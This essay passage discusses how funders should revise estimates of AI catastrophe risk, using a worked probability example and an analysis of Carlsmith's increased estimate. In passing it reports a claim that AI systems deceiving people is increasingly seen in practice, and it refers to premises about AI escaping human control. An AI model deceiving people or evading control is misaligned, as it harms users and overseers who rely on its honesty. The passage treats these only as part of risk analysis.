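Funders can be right to worry more about AI as it progresses, but still raise their estimates of risk too far. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith described how people who had not been worried about AI became much more worried after trying a new model such as GPT-4. That makes sense if the model surprised them or they had also learned something else, such as that experts were resigning over the danger. It makes less sense if they had expected the progress. Suppose a funder puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and the probability of rapid progress at 80%. It might plan to raise its estimate of catastrophe to 12% if progress is rapid and lower it to 2% if progress stalls, since the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 10%. A rise to 12% is then both justified and the most likely outcome. If the funder's estimate rises to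 20% after it sees only the progress it expected, it has overreacted or its original 10% was too low.

Faster AI progress can explain only part of Carlsmith's own revision. It makes the first premise, that people will be able to build such systems by 2070, more probable, but raising that premise from 65% to certainty would have increased the total from 5% to only about 8% if nothing else had changed. The rest of the rise has to come from the premises about incentives, control, damage and recovery. 80,000 Hours now says that theoretical reasons for concern, such as the potential for AI systems to deceive people, are increasingly appearing in practice. That evidence would bear on those premises, but much of it came after the May 2022 revision. Carlsmith may have found the arguments stronger on reflection, corrected for a method that produces low answers, or moved towards the views of worried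 colleagues. A revised probability for each premise would have narrowed this down, but the notes give only the total.
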